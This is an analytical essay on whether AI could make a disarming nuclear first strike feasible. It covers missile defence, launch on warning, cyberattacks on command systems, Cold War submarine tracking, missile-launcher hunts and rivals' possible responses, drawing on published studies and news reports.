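No interceptor is operational in orbit yet. Twelve companies passed ground tests in August 2026 in a competition with $3.2 billion in prizes, and flight tests will start in 2027. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) gives summer 2028 as the target for a first working capability. Golden Dome's deputy director said in November that the programme's command software had "passed with flying colors" in several tests, but the Pentagon has released few details of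 them.

Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system broadly matching the executive order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with 60 per cent going to the orbiting interceptors. The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems. Guetlein says outside analysts have misunderstood the design, but the Pentagon refused the CBO's requests for briefings on it. In November 2026, Senate appropriators called for an independent estimate. Guetlein warned in August that a failure to agree on funding for 2027 could jeopardise the programme.

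The CBO judges that even the $1.2 trillion system could not stop a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack. Lamb and Grego call a comprehensive system "almost certainly technically infeasible". According to the American Physical Society study, American defences will probably remain weak for 15 years even against North Korea. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reports that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disagreed with an earlier edition of that study. The head of the Space Force has said he is confident that American industry can solve the technical problems.

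None of these assessments considers a state that has used AI to make weapons far cheaper, and all assume that the enemy's arsenal is intact. But the physicists' model has ten North Korean missiles, about as many as a nearly disarmed major power might have left, and Russian and Chinese missiles are harder to intercept. The study is therefore more relevant to Pimpale's scenario than its focus on North Korea suggests. AI could change the study's conclusions about cost much more easily than those about orbits, burn times and balloons.

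### Racing the warning

Interception is much easier if the first strike destroys the rival's silo missiles before they launch. To launch on warning, a state has to complete several steps in order. Satellites detect the heat of the attacking missiles' engines, and radars later confirm that warheads are coming over the horizon. Commanders pass the information to the leaders, who decide whether the attack is real, who is responsible and how to respond. The order then goes out with codes that prove it is genuine. Finally, crews fire the missiles, which have to clear their silos before the warheads arrive.

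A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Lieber and Press argued in 2006 that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand a warning and respond. If it took another two minutes to detect the launch and five to send and carry out the order, they would have eight minutes to spare. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast can reach even inland targets in about ten minutes, which would leave them 12 minutes short. Nuclear weapons stationed in orbit could arrive sooner still, but the Outer Space Treaty bans them.

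This part of a disarming strike depends least on AI, as Pimpale recognises. Submarines that can fire from close range have existed for decades, but an attacker would need enough of them in the right places. Lieber and Press calculated that destroying all of Russia's fixed nuclear targets would take 2,890 warheads. The United States now has about 970 on its submarines, including those in port, and gathering the submarines near Russia's coast would risk revealing the attack. Many of the warheads would have to come on slower missiles, leaving Russia more time to respond. More accurate weapons would reduce the number needed, though probably not enough for submarines to destroy all the targets alone.

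It is uncertain whether governments would launch on warning. An American presidential directive of 1981 said the country would not rely on launching irrevocably before an attack had landed, and an official said in 1997 that the policy was to confirm detonations before launching. The Soviet Union also generally planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. Russia and China have since moved towards launching on warning, but Pimpale suspects that in practice the United States, Russia and China would all wait for at least one explosion.

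False alarms give leaders good reason to wait. In 1983 a Soviet warning satellite registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as American missiles. A few years earlier, a false report of hundreds of incoming missiles came within a minute of reaching President Carter. An attacker could exploit this caution, because any doubt about the warning makes leaders want more evidence, and a delay of a few minutes might be enough to lose the silos.

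Submarines already at sea do not have to fire before an attacker's warheads land, so shortening the warning time gains the attacker nothing unless it can also find the submarines or intercept their missiles.

### What cyberattacks could delay

A cyberattack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could make warning data late or unreliable, so that leaders wait for confirmation, or it could slow the launch order on its way to the forces. Pimpale considers this the part of launch on warning where AI helps an attacker most, because the work is almost entirely software and intelligence. He also calls it the hardest part to guarantee.

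AI systems can already find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Command systems contain a lot of old software, which almost certainly has flaws. It would be unwise to assume that command systems are safe just because human hackers have not visibly broken into them.

But success against ordinary software is weak evidence that similar attacks would work on nuclear command networks. An AI looking for flaws in a public program can study the code, try thousands of ideas and see at once which ones work. The software that runs a nuclear command network is secret, and much of the network has no connection to the internet. Isolation is not a complete defence, since the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, got into isolated computers at an Iranian nuclear plant and damaged centrifuges. But Stuxnet's makers could let the damage build up over months, while an attack on a nuclear command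 network would have to work on the first attempt, within a specific window of a few minutes.

The owner of a command system can search it for flaws with the same AI an attacker would use. The owner's search is easier because it has the source code, and it can repair the flaws it finds. A large AI lead would weaken this advantage if the attacker's models could find flaws that the owner's models missed. Known flaws in old systems can also be slow to repair.

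An attacker that broke into a command system would have to keep its access until the day of the strike. Routine updates, new equipment and new codes can cut off this access even if the owner suspects nothing. If the chance of losing access were 3 per cent each month, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of still having it after two years would be 48 per cent. The attacker could check whether it still had access, but every check would risk discovery. If the owner found the intruder, it might put its forces on alert, and the attacker would lose surprise as well as access.

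Redundancy makes orders harder to block, because an order has to get through only once. Suppose a state can reach its missile crews by five routes and an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of blocking each. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has a 33 per cent chance of blocking all five. The routes may share software or equipment, so one flaw could affect several. But some routes are physically very different, such as buried cables, satellites and several kinds of radio, and a single piece of malware is unlikely to disable them all.

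The effects of an attack on a command system are hard to predict, even when the attacker has good access. An attacker may know that it can shut down a computer but not how the people who depend on that computer will respond. Officers who lose a warning feed in quiet times might blame a technical fault, but in a crisis they might conclude that an attack had begun and send every launcher out of its garrison.

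How much an attacker gains by delaying a launch order depends on the weapon. Silos are the easiest to send orders to, because a state can lay redundant cables to them cheaply, but a delay of minutes could give the attacker time to destroy them. Messages to submarines are easier to disrupt, since only very low radio frequencies penetrate seawater and the transmitters on land are large and few. Pimpale concludes that an attacker could probably delay retaliation by submarines, but a submarine can wait for weeks, so blocking the order only postpones retaliation unless the attacker can find the submarine in that time.

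Even a delay in retaliation could help the attacker's missile defences. Ten submarines firing on a single order could overload interceptors that would cope if the same submarines fired one at a time over several days. The delay would also give the attacker time to demand surrender while the rival's cities were still intact.

### When nobody can give the order

The attacker could also try to kill the leaders who would order retaliation, which strategists call decapitation. Nuclear powers have prepared for this for decades. Pimpale thinks a decapitation strike could not realistically prevent retaliation, but he very roughly estimates that it would delay retaliation by ten minutes. In the earlier example of a 30-minute missile flight, that delay would use up the eight spare minutes.

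The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leadership. As far as outsiders know, Perimeter gives officers in a bunker the authority to launch if they cannot reach the leadership, and they decide what to do. Popular accounts describe it as a machine that launches the missiles by itself, but according to a retired Soviet general, planners considered full automation and rejected it because it could start a war by accident. Russia reportedly still operates Perimeter. An attacker that destroyed the Kremlin would also have to disable Perimeter without ever having seen it work, and might not know who the officers were or what instructions they had. American presidents have also delegated some nuclear authority to military commanders in advance, but the details are secret.

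Britain's arrangement is much simpler. Each new prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each of the four ballistic missile submarines, and the letter stays in a safe on board. If the commander concludes that an attack has destroyed the British government, he opens the letter and follows its instructions. The prime minister may have ordered him to retaliate, ordered him not to, or left the decision to him. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so nobody else knows which option the prime minister chose.

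No cyberattack could change a letter in a submarine's safe, however capable the AI behind it. Cutting the submarine off from London would not reliably prevent retaliation either, since a long silence is one of the signs that would lead the commander to open the letter. But the letters do not guarantee a second strike, because a prime minister may have decided that killing millions of people after deterrence had failed would serve no purpose, and an attacker might gamble on that.

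Fallback arrangements like these also make it dangerous for an attacker to disable a rival's command system. After a strike that destroyed most of the rival's weapons but spared its cities, the rival's leaders might prefer to negotiate. But if the attacker had killed them or cut them off from their submarines, nobody could order the remaining crews to hold their fire.

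## What earlier hunts for submarines and mobile missiles showed

During the Cold War, the United States tried to find the Soviet Union's second-strike forces. For about twenty years its navy could follow many of the Soviet missile submarines that came within range of America, and in the 1980s its intelligence agencies tried to locate Soviet mobile missiles. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, the political scientists Long and Green (2015) use declassified documents, official histories and officers' recollections to argue that most civilian experts were wrong to think both kinds of weapon practically impossible to target.

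Experts had made a similar mistake in the 1950s. Many analysts at RAND, the research institute that did much of the early work on nuclear strategy, assumed that the United States could not find bomber bases in a country as closed as the Soviet Union. But by then American intelligence had debriefed over 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists. Two RAND analysts had clearance to see the results. One of them, Andrew Marshall, complained in 1960 that his colleagues looked like "babes in the woods" in front of Air Force audiences.

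### Following Soviet submarines

Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to sail far out into the ocean to threaten the United States. Those based in the north had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. *The Third Battle* (Coté, 2003), a history of American anti-submarine warfare, describes how the US Navy waited for them there.

The US Navy laid lines of underwater microphones on the seabed, a network known as SOSUS. It used a layer of the deep ocean that traps sound. Sound slows down as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises, and it bends towards the depth where it travels slowest. Noise caught in this layer can travel hundreds of miles. Machinery on Soviet submarines gave off steady tones that computers on shore could pick out. The network had 22 installations by 1974 and 36 by 1981.

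SOSUS gave only a rough position, so an aircraft or an attack submarine had to locate the Soviet submarine more precisely. The attack submarine would then follow from behind, where the Soviet crew could not hear it, sometimes for the whole patrol. If it lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the target again. The Americans also recorded the sound of each submarine they followed, which made it easier to recognise next time. Long and Green report that American submarines collided with the ones they were trailing at least three times in 1970.

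The navy hid how well this worked. Aircraft following up a SOSUS contact listened without sending out pulses, and crews often practised on fishing trawlers. By 1983 the navy had been trailing a good part of the Soviet submarine fleet for over a decade, yet that year the physicist Richard Garwin called it inconceivable that anyone could secretly trail a whole fleet for long. His claim was closer to the truth for the newer Soviet submarines.

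In the 1980s the Soviet Union had about 65 ballistic missile submarines. By Coté's figures, 80 to 90 per cent of them were in port at any time, which left roughly 6 to 13 at sea. According to Stefanick, the United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985, nearly twice as many as now. If a fifth of them were on forward patrol, as Coté suggests, about 19 were available, enough in theory to follow every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

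Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later recalled knowing every Soviet submarine by hull number and having an attack submarine trailing those at sea. He was confident that he could do "something quite serious to the Soviet SSBN force" at short notice. This is the strongest testimony that Long and Green cite, but it is one commander's memory and covers only the Pacific, and "something quite serious" is less than destroying every submarine. Most of what signals intelligence contributed is still secret, as are the details of American operations near Soviet bases in the last decade of the Cold War.

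### How the Soviet Union escaped

The Soviet navy first reduced its exposure by changing where its submarines patrolled. The Yankee class, which entered service in 1968, had to pass the American barriers to get within range. The Delta class had missiles that could reach the United States from the Barents Sea, so it could stay there, protected by the rest of the fleet.

Making submarines quiet took much longer. American designers put the machinery on flexible mounts in the early 1960s, so less vibration reached the hull. The Soviet Union probably did not adopt the technique until the Victor III of 1978. It also needed imported Japanese machine tools to make quieter propellers. With the Akula class, it finally had a submarine that could evade SOSUS. One participant told Coté that "the entire Navy had to deploy" to keep track of a single Akula.

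| Soviet change | Date | Years after the first Yankee | Effect on the hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta missile submarines | From 1973 | 5 | Seabed barriers no longer lay between the submarines and their targets |
| Bastions guarded by attack submarines | Mid to late 1970s | About 7 to 11 | They had to enter defended waters |
| Victor III attack submarine | 1978 | 10 | They could no longer count on hearing it from far away |
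| Akula attack submarine | Mid-1980s | About 17 | They struggled to keep contact at all |

The most important change therefore came after about five years, but this figure probably understates how long the Soviet Union would have needed to respond to a surprise. A submarine and its missile take years to design, so Moscow must have ordered the Delta well before 1973, and it may have wanted the longer range anyway. Also, the two quietest classes in the table were attack submarines, and Soviet missile submarines stayed noisier.

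The Soviet Union learned how vulnerable its missile submarines were partly from a spy. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling secrets to the Soviets in late 1967, and his ring operated until 1985. Coté says the ring's information revealed this vulnerability to them, but does not say exactly when they understood it. They could have begun to learn of it as early as 1968, and their exercises suggest that they knew by the mid or late 1970s. The collisions were also a clue, since a crew hit from behind knew that another vessel had been following it.

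The Americans did not know Moscow had discovered that they were tracking its submarines. US naval intelligence watched the Soviet fleet turn to protecting its missile submarines in the 1970s but could not explain the change until the Walker spy ring was arrested in 1985. The navy was also slow to see that its advantage was shrinking. Its technical experts had wrongly predicted quieter Soviet submarines so often that they had lost credibility, and when the Victor III appeared, the navy took about three years to realise how quiet it was. An attacker planning a first strike could make the same mistakes, relying on a method that its rival had already discovered or that had stopped working.

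### The search for Soviet mobile missiles

The Soviet Union deployed its first truck-mounted intercontinental missile, the SS-25, in 1985. That July, President Reagan signed a directive ordering an urgent programme to attack such targets. According to a declassified National Security Agency history, the standard was to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force. Even at 75 per cent, a quarter of the launchers would have survived, each with a nuclear missile.

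Long and Green explain how radio traffic could have revealed where the launchers were. An SS-25 launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a support truck with a field kitchen and at least one security vehicle, and the crews probably had to radio one another and headquarters. Satellites could trace a transmission only to an area several kilometres across. But if the NSA could read the messages, it could learn over time which piece of forest a crew meant by a particular code name. After that, one routine report would be enough to locate the launcher.

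Striking a launcher before it moved away was a separate problem. A 1988 analysis found that, with better procedures, the Air Force could retarget ten Minuteman missiles in just under 12 minutes. With a flight of about 30 minutes, the launcher's last known position would have been about 42 minutes old when the warheads arrived. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could by then have been anywhere in an area of about 2,500 square kilometres. The United States also worked on a stealthy drone to watch the launchers continuously, but cancelled it when the Cold War ended.

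It is unclear how well any of this worked. Censors removed both pages on the agency's contribution from the NSA history. Long and Green rely instead on the intelligence historian Matthew Aid, who says the agency intercepted communications from two other mobile missiles, the rail-based SS-24 and the shorter-range SS-20. They also cite a Russian officer who said that intercepts had revealed the SS-24's location, but he was quoting the Western press. For the SS-25, they only infer that the same methods would probably have worked.

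These sources show that the United States thought the problem worth a great deal of money and had some success, but they cannot show what share of the launchers it could have found on a given day. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any point in the Cold War.

Long and Green also mention a flaw in Soviet communications that would have let the United States stop the high command from sending orders to its missiles, submarines and aircraft. The Soviets apparently fixed it. If the account is accurate, it is a precedent for blocking retaliation at the command stage, but Long and Green cite only one source for it, and nobody tested the method in a war.

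### The Scud hunt of 1991

Sceptics of counterforce usually point to the Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles from trucks at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The official *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), the usual source, reports about 1,500 sorties against Scud launchers and not one mobile launcher confirmed destroyed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* counts 2,493 sorties against "Scud targets", apparently a wider category. The same magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* reports that UN inspectors later found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any mobile launchers. A crew could be five miles from its launch site within ten minutes, so a pilot had 78 square miles to search.

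The hunt may still have reduced Iraq's rate of fire. A declassified Air Force account on GulfLINK (1996), a US government archive, says that Iraq fired about five missiles a day in the first ten days and about one a day in the remaining 33. It attributes the drop to the hunt, although Iraq may also have been saving missiles. In all, Iraq fired 86 missiles at the two countries. Even one a day would be far too many if the missiles carried nuclear warheads.

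Long and Green think the Scud hunt is a misleading guide to nuclear war. The coalition had not mapped the launch sites and hiding places beforehand, and *Attacking the Mobile Ballistic Missile Threat in the Post–Cold War Environment* (Stanley, 2006) likewise calls the effort "haphazard and unsuccessful". The pilots also took few risks, because the Scuds were inaccurate and could not reach America. A Scud on its truck weighs about 40 tonnes, compared with about 105 for an SS-25, so the Scud is easier to hide. The coalition also had to hit each truck with a conventional bomb, while a nuclear warhead can miss by a kilometre or two and still destroy a launcher.

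These are good reasons not to treat the 1991 result as typical. Long and Green's remaining argument is weaker. Iraqi crews communicated by landline and courier, so the Americans had little to intercept. Long and Green doubt that a nuclear state would do the same, because it would make the missiles slow to use and hard to control. But a state that believed its rival could read every radio message might accept those drawbacks, at least during a crisis. It could also let commanders fire on their own authority, though governments have been reluctant to do that.

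### Iran in 2026

The American and Israeli air war against Iran in 2026 tested newer methods, though the public evidence is mostly press reports of classified assessments and claims by the two sides. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026) describes how Iran spread its launchers around the country and hid them in barns, in thickets and under bridges. A crew that drove out to fire could expect drones and satellites overhead and an attack within minutes.

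The attackers did far better than in 1991. The Israeli air force says that it alone destroyed more than 300 launchers, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, considers Israel's campaign the year before arguably the first to hit mobile launchers in large numbers. But the gains came early. Israeli officials said in mid-March that about two-thirds of the launchers were gone, and that figure had hardly changed after another week of heavy bombing, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026).

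Later estimates of what was left differed widely. In early April, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN that American intelligence thought roughly half the launchers were intact. Ynetnews' *US intelligence* reported that Israeli officials put the share still in operation at about 25 per cent. By early May, the American figure was about 70 per cent, according to Kyiv Post's *US Intel Says Iran Retains Most Missile Sites*.

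Much of the difference comes from underground launchers, which the Israeli figure left out and the American one may have included. Bombing a tunnel entrance can trap a launcher without damaging it, and Iran had regained access to most of its sites and underground facilities by May. Trapping launchers for a few weeks is a real success in a conventional war, but it would be much less useful against a nuclear state, which could dig them out and retaliate later.

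In November, officials' estimates of Iran's remaining missiles still ranged from 1,500 to 2,500, even though Iran had lost most of its air defences and the attackers had had weeks to inspect the damage. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*, said that confidence in such estimates can be "extremely low" even with all the classified information. A state that had just attacked a nuclear rival would need a much more accurate count within minutes to know where to aim its second wave.

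### Why exposure did not lead to a first strike

The United States could follow Soviet submarines but never used that ability to start a war. This is only weak evidence of restraint, because by the 1970s the Soviet Union also had more than a thousand missiles in silos that it could launch within minutes. Sinking every submarine would not have prevented retaliation, so no president had the option of a safe first strike.

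The early 1960s are a better test. Satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had almost no working intercontinental missiles, and President Kennedy ordered officials to draft a first-strike plan based on this. He did not use the plan, and scholars still argue about whether it could have worked. Richard Betts thinks the United States lost the ability to limit Soviet retaliation when its nuclear monopoly ended, while Daryl Press thinks it kept that ability until the early 1960s. The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines was incomplete. Five submarines left for the Caribbean in early October 1962, shortly before the Cuban missile crisis, and the navy set up its barrier too late to catch them. It first detected them near the ships blockading Cuba.

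The advantage at sea changed American plans for a conventional war. Under a strategy the navy made public in 1986, its attack submarines would enter the bastions and sink Soviet missile submarines over a month or two of fighting in Europe. The navy hoped this would shift the nuclear balance in America's favor and tie down the best Soviet attack submarines. At least three times in the 1980s it sent its whole attack submarine force to sea within days, partly to impress Moscow. Coté notes that most outside analysts thought the strategy would fail, but the Soviet navy behaved as if it would succeed. So the ability to hunt submarines gave the United States leverage even though it fell far short of a disarming strike. It also created a danger that the Soviet Union would lose its submarines one by one in a conventional war and have to decide how long to wait before using the missiles it had left.

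### Where AI could be different

The Cold War is probably least useful as a guide to how quickly detection could improve. SOSUS improved gradually over two decades, and the Soviet Union had years to build new submarines. A better AI system could improve a whole network of existing sensors within months. Even a rival that noticed at once might be unable to build new forces in time, and would have to change how it used the ones it had.

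The Soviet Union also had a fairly good idea of what to fix. An American official told Congress in 1965 that there were "no secrets or no real magic" in making submarines quiet, only a lot of careful engineering. But if an AI found launchers by combining faint clues, their owner might not know which clue to remove. Russia and China have already adopted the easiest Soviet remedies, long-range missiles and defended home waters. Their submarines therefore start out safer than the Soviet Yankee-class submarines did, but fewer simple improvements remain.

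AI would still need data about the force it was trying to find. American crews spent years following submarines to record how they sounded, and Long and Green stress that nobody can work out a missile force's habits overnight. A sudden breakthrough against a well-hidden force is therefore less likely, unless a state has already spent decades collecting recordings, intercepts and images that its analysts could not fully use. A new model could search all of that at once, although the habits it found would be useful only if the rival still had them.

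## How nuclear-armed rivals would respond

A state that fears losing its second strike will try to protect it, and some ways of doing so could start the war it wants to avoid. How much time it has depends on how fast AI improves the attacker's methods and how fast the state can adapt. Suppose the attacker needs time *a* to get a new method working, while its rival needs time *n* to notice the project and then time *r* to respond. The rival is vulnerable for

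*W* = *n* + *r* − *a*.

Strategists call this period a window of vulnerability. If *W* is zero or negative, no window opens.

In one hypothetical case, a constellation of radar satellites takes four years to launch. A rival that notices after one year and spends another putting up nets and building decoys is ready two years early. In a second hypothetical case, software that searches recordings a navy already owns takes only six months to be ready. If the rival finds out two years after work on it began and needs a month to change its patrols, it is vulnerable for 19 months. If the only remedy is a quieter class of submarine that takes ten years to build, it is vulnerable for eleven and a half years.

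Neither side knows all three numbers, so a state may respond to a window that does not exist. In the late 1970s, American critics of arms control warned of a "window of vulnerability" in which Soviet missiles could destroy US silos. A commission appointed by President Reagan played down the danger in 1983 because submarines and bombers would survive such an attack. By then the fear had helped justify the MX missile, and the United States later put 50 of them in existing silos, which the critics had considered vulnerable.

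Karl Mueller, a contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can do. Another contributor, Sarah Kreps, thinks the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because it makes companies and governments cut corners. In the formula, openness shortens *n* and speed shortens *a*. A faster race would therefore help only if it were also more open, but a state close to a military breakthrough has good reason to hide its progress.

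Computers can also make unfounded fears look objective. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it mainly data that confirmed their suspicions, and its results contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise. A modern AI system would be far more capable, but it could still overstate the risk if officials chose its data the same way.

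### Hiding more and building more

Decoys and dispersal are the safest responses, because they make a force harder to destroy without making it better at attacking. Camouflage nets and dummy trucks are cheap, but keeping more launchers and submarines on patrol costs more in crews and maintenance, and moving live warheads on public roads risks crashes and theft. A state that always keeps some launchers on the road can at least avoid sending them all out at once in a crisis, a move that a rival might mistake for preparation to attack.

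Building more weapons is slower and more expensive. If a smaller share of an arsenal would survive an attack, the state needs a proportionally larger arsenal to keep the same number of surviving warheads. A state with 600 warheads that expects 10 per cent to survive would have 60 left. If better sensors cut that share to 4 per cent, it would need 1,500 warheads to have 60 left. These totals happen to match the growth that *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) projects for China by 2035, but that does not show that Chinese planners reasoned this way.

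Building more missiles would do little to protect a state from an attacker that can find everything. *The Standstill Conundrum* points out that each new missile might be vulnerable as soon as the state deployed it. New silos would at least force the attacker to use more warheads. The quickest way to enlarge a force is to load stored warheads onto existing missiles, and the United States has about 1,900 undeployed warheads in its stockpile. But loading more warheads onto a submarine does not increase the number of submarines the attacker has to find.

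With larger arsenals, crews have more weapons to move and maintain, which raises the risk of accidents. The greater danger is probably political, because a rival cannot easily tell a force built to survive from one built to strike first, and may build more weapons of its own.

### New ways to deliver a warhead

A state that expects an attacker to find or intercept its missiles can look for other ways to deliver a warhead. Fearon mentions hypersonic gliders and weapons that travel partway around the earth in orbit, because both can change course unpredictably. He also suggests that states could hide weapons on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside a rival's territory. He passes on a suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal, the United States in Lake Superior and China in Lake Qinghai. No foreign navy could follow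 them there, although Lake Qinghai is only about 30 metres deep.

Some of these ideas would make nuclear weapons much harder to control. A government could not easily guard or recall a bomb hidden abroad, and war could start if the bomb were found. Weapons in orbit would be illegal, and they would be close enough to their targets to look like preparation for a surprise attack.

Russia's Poseidon, the best-known weapon of this kind, is a large, nuclear-powered torpedo that steers itself over long distances and carries a nuclear warhead. It would pass beneath any missile defence, but it does less to prevent detection, because a submarine would normally carry it and an attacker could hunt that submarine like any other, unless Russia had already placed the weapons on the seabed.

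Nuclear-powered weapons are also dangerous to their owners. In 2019 an explosion at a Russian test site killed at least five specialists. American officials linked it to a nuclear-powered cruise missile that Russia was developing alongside Poseidon.

### What has driven recent changes

President Putin unveiled Poseidon and several other weapons in March 2018, presenting them as a reply to American missile defences and to the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Fearon also thinks these concerns contributed to the programme. In October 2025 Putin announced that Russia had tested Poseidon with its reactor running. By then Golden Dome had given Russia another reason to want the weapon, but the programme was already many years old.

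China says much less about its reasons. On 6 July 2026, one of its submarines fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. The official announcement was one line long, according to ABC News' *China test-launches ballistic missile from submarine in the Pacific* (2026). A navy spokesman quoted in Global Times' *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026) called the launch a routine part of annual training that was not aimed at any country. Several countries in the region condemned the launch, as Hill (2026) reports in *China test launches strategic SLBM*.

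Chinese analysts gave fuller explanations. In *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (Guo and Liang, 2026), Song Zhongping thought the missile was very probably a JL-3 and that the navy urgently needed to test it over nearly its full range. Another analyst, Zhang Junshe, said submarines could still retaliate if an enemy suppressed China's land-based missiles and bombers, and that the test showed they could do so from anywhere in the western Pacific. Both analysts were speaking to state media, so their comments are better evidence of what China wants others to believe than of why the navy held the test. China had also fired a land-based intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

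Fear of an American first strike is a plausible motive for China's wider build-up, and better American sensors would strengthen that fear. But researchers spotted the new silo fields in 2021, before the current AI boom, and China has never explained how many warheads it wants or why.

The United States is replacing its silo missiles, submarines and bombers, and the documented reason is mainly their age. The Minuteman III entered service in 1970 and the oldest of the current submarines in the 1980s, and most of the replacement programmes took shape in the 2010s. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that operating and modernising American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years. The navy clearly had detection in mind when it chose a quieter electric drive for the new submarines, but it made that choice before AI was a major concern. AI may now be adding to the pressure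 on all three countries to modernise, but the public record does not show that it caused any of these programmes.

### Launching sooner

A state that doubts its weapons would survive an attack can plan to launch on warning. If it already has warning satellites and radars, this costs less than building hundreds of missiles. However, the policy suits submarines badly because they are slow to receive orders. *The Standstill Conundrum* warns that once submarines and mobile missiles are easy to find, leaders could face the same pressure to "use or lose" them as they do with silos today.

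Shorter decision times increase the risk of accidental war. If a serious false alarm occurred once every five years and leaders launched in response to one in a thousand, the chance of an accidental launch over 50 years would be about 1 per cent. If having less time to decide led them to launch in response to one in a hundred, the chance would rise to almost 10 per cent.

AI could lower the risk of launching on a false alarm by making warning systems more accurate and giving leaders more time to think. But people may trust these systems too much. If AI made false alarms four times rarer but leaders became ten times more likely to act on each one, the overall risk would be two and a half times as high. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov questioned a false alarm in 1983, and Schwartz and Horowitz cite the worry that an officer used to relying on AI might not. Developers would also have very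 little data from real nuclear attacks to train such a system.

Delegating authority to officers protects against an attack on the leadership, but more people could then start a war by mistake or against orders. An automated system would go further and launch without any human decision. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States may need one because newer weapons leave leaders so little time to respond. But such a system could also make mistakes faster than people could correct them, and nobody could undo a nuclear launch. In 2010 automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, though the market recovered.

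### Whether automated threats work

A state might also automate its weapons to make its threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, but a computer does not factor in the consequences unless someone programs it to. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on the British public and members of Parliament.

In the experiment's scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Participants first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, then an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. In one version Putin kept control of the decision to fire, while in the other an AI system would fire automatically if Russia's sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.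 Both versions said British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

The explicit threats had a clear effect. In the first study, the share of participants who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line rose from 35 per cent to 56 per cent. Support for crossing it fell from 54 per cent to 45 per cent. The table shows the difference automation made compared with an explicit threat that left Putin in control.

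| Participants | Date | Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Willingness to cross Putin's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Strong opposition at 20 per cent instead of 10.9 |
| About 1,060 members of the public | February 2024 | Significantly higher | No significant difference |
| 117 members of Parliament | October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1 per cent against 38.5) | Support about 9 percentage points lower |

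The first study's wording favoured a strong result because it said that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence from the later studies. The members of Parliament saw both kinds of explicit threat, in random order. They were somewhat less willing to defy the automated one, by only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, even though they did not think it much more likely to lead to a nuclear attack. Perhaps they were less sure of their estimates, or expected that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

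The evidence that explicit threats work better than vague ones is therefore stronger than the evidence for automation. Participants in the experiment were also told that the system was switched on, whereas a real government would have to prove this to a rival that would suspect a hidden off switch. The scenario concerned a threat made to protect a conquest, so the experiment does not show whether automation makes retaliation after a first strike more credible.

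Automated threats also have drawbacks. In the first study, members of the public thought an accidental launch was over 13 percentage points more likely when a machine was in control, although the members of Parliament saw no significant difference. Explicit threats of either kind increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz list the United States, China, France and Britain as having made policy commitments to limit AI and automation in nuclear command, but not Russia, which inherited the Perimeter system.

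### Attacking satellites and AI projects

A state could destroy the attacker's satellites instead of hiding from them. Schwartz and Horowitz say that Russia is developing a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon, which Russia denies. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable satellites over a wide area, including those of neutral countries and the state that set it off. If the damaged satellites also carried nuclear warnings or orders, their owner might think a first strike had begun.

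A state could also attack the AI that might produce a disarming capability, before anyone had built the satellites or missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt a training run, launch an open cyberattack or, in extreme cases, bomb data centres. Because each state expects sabotage, none tries to pull too far ahead. To make the arrangement safer, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on how such a confrontation would escalate and to build data centres away from cities.

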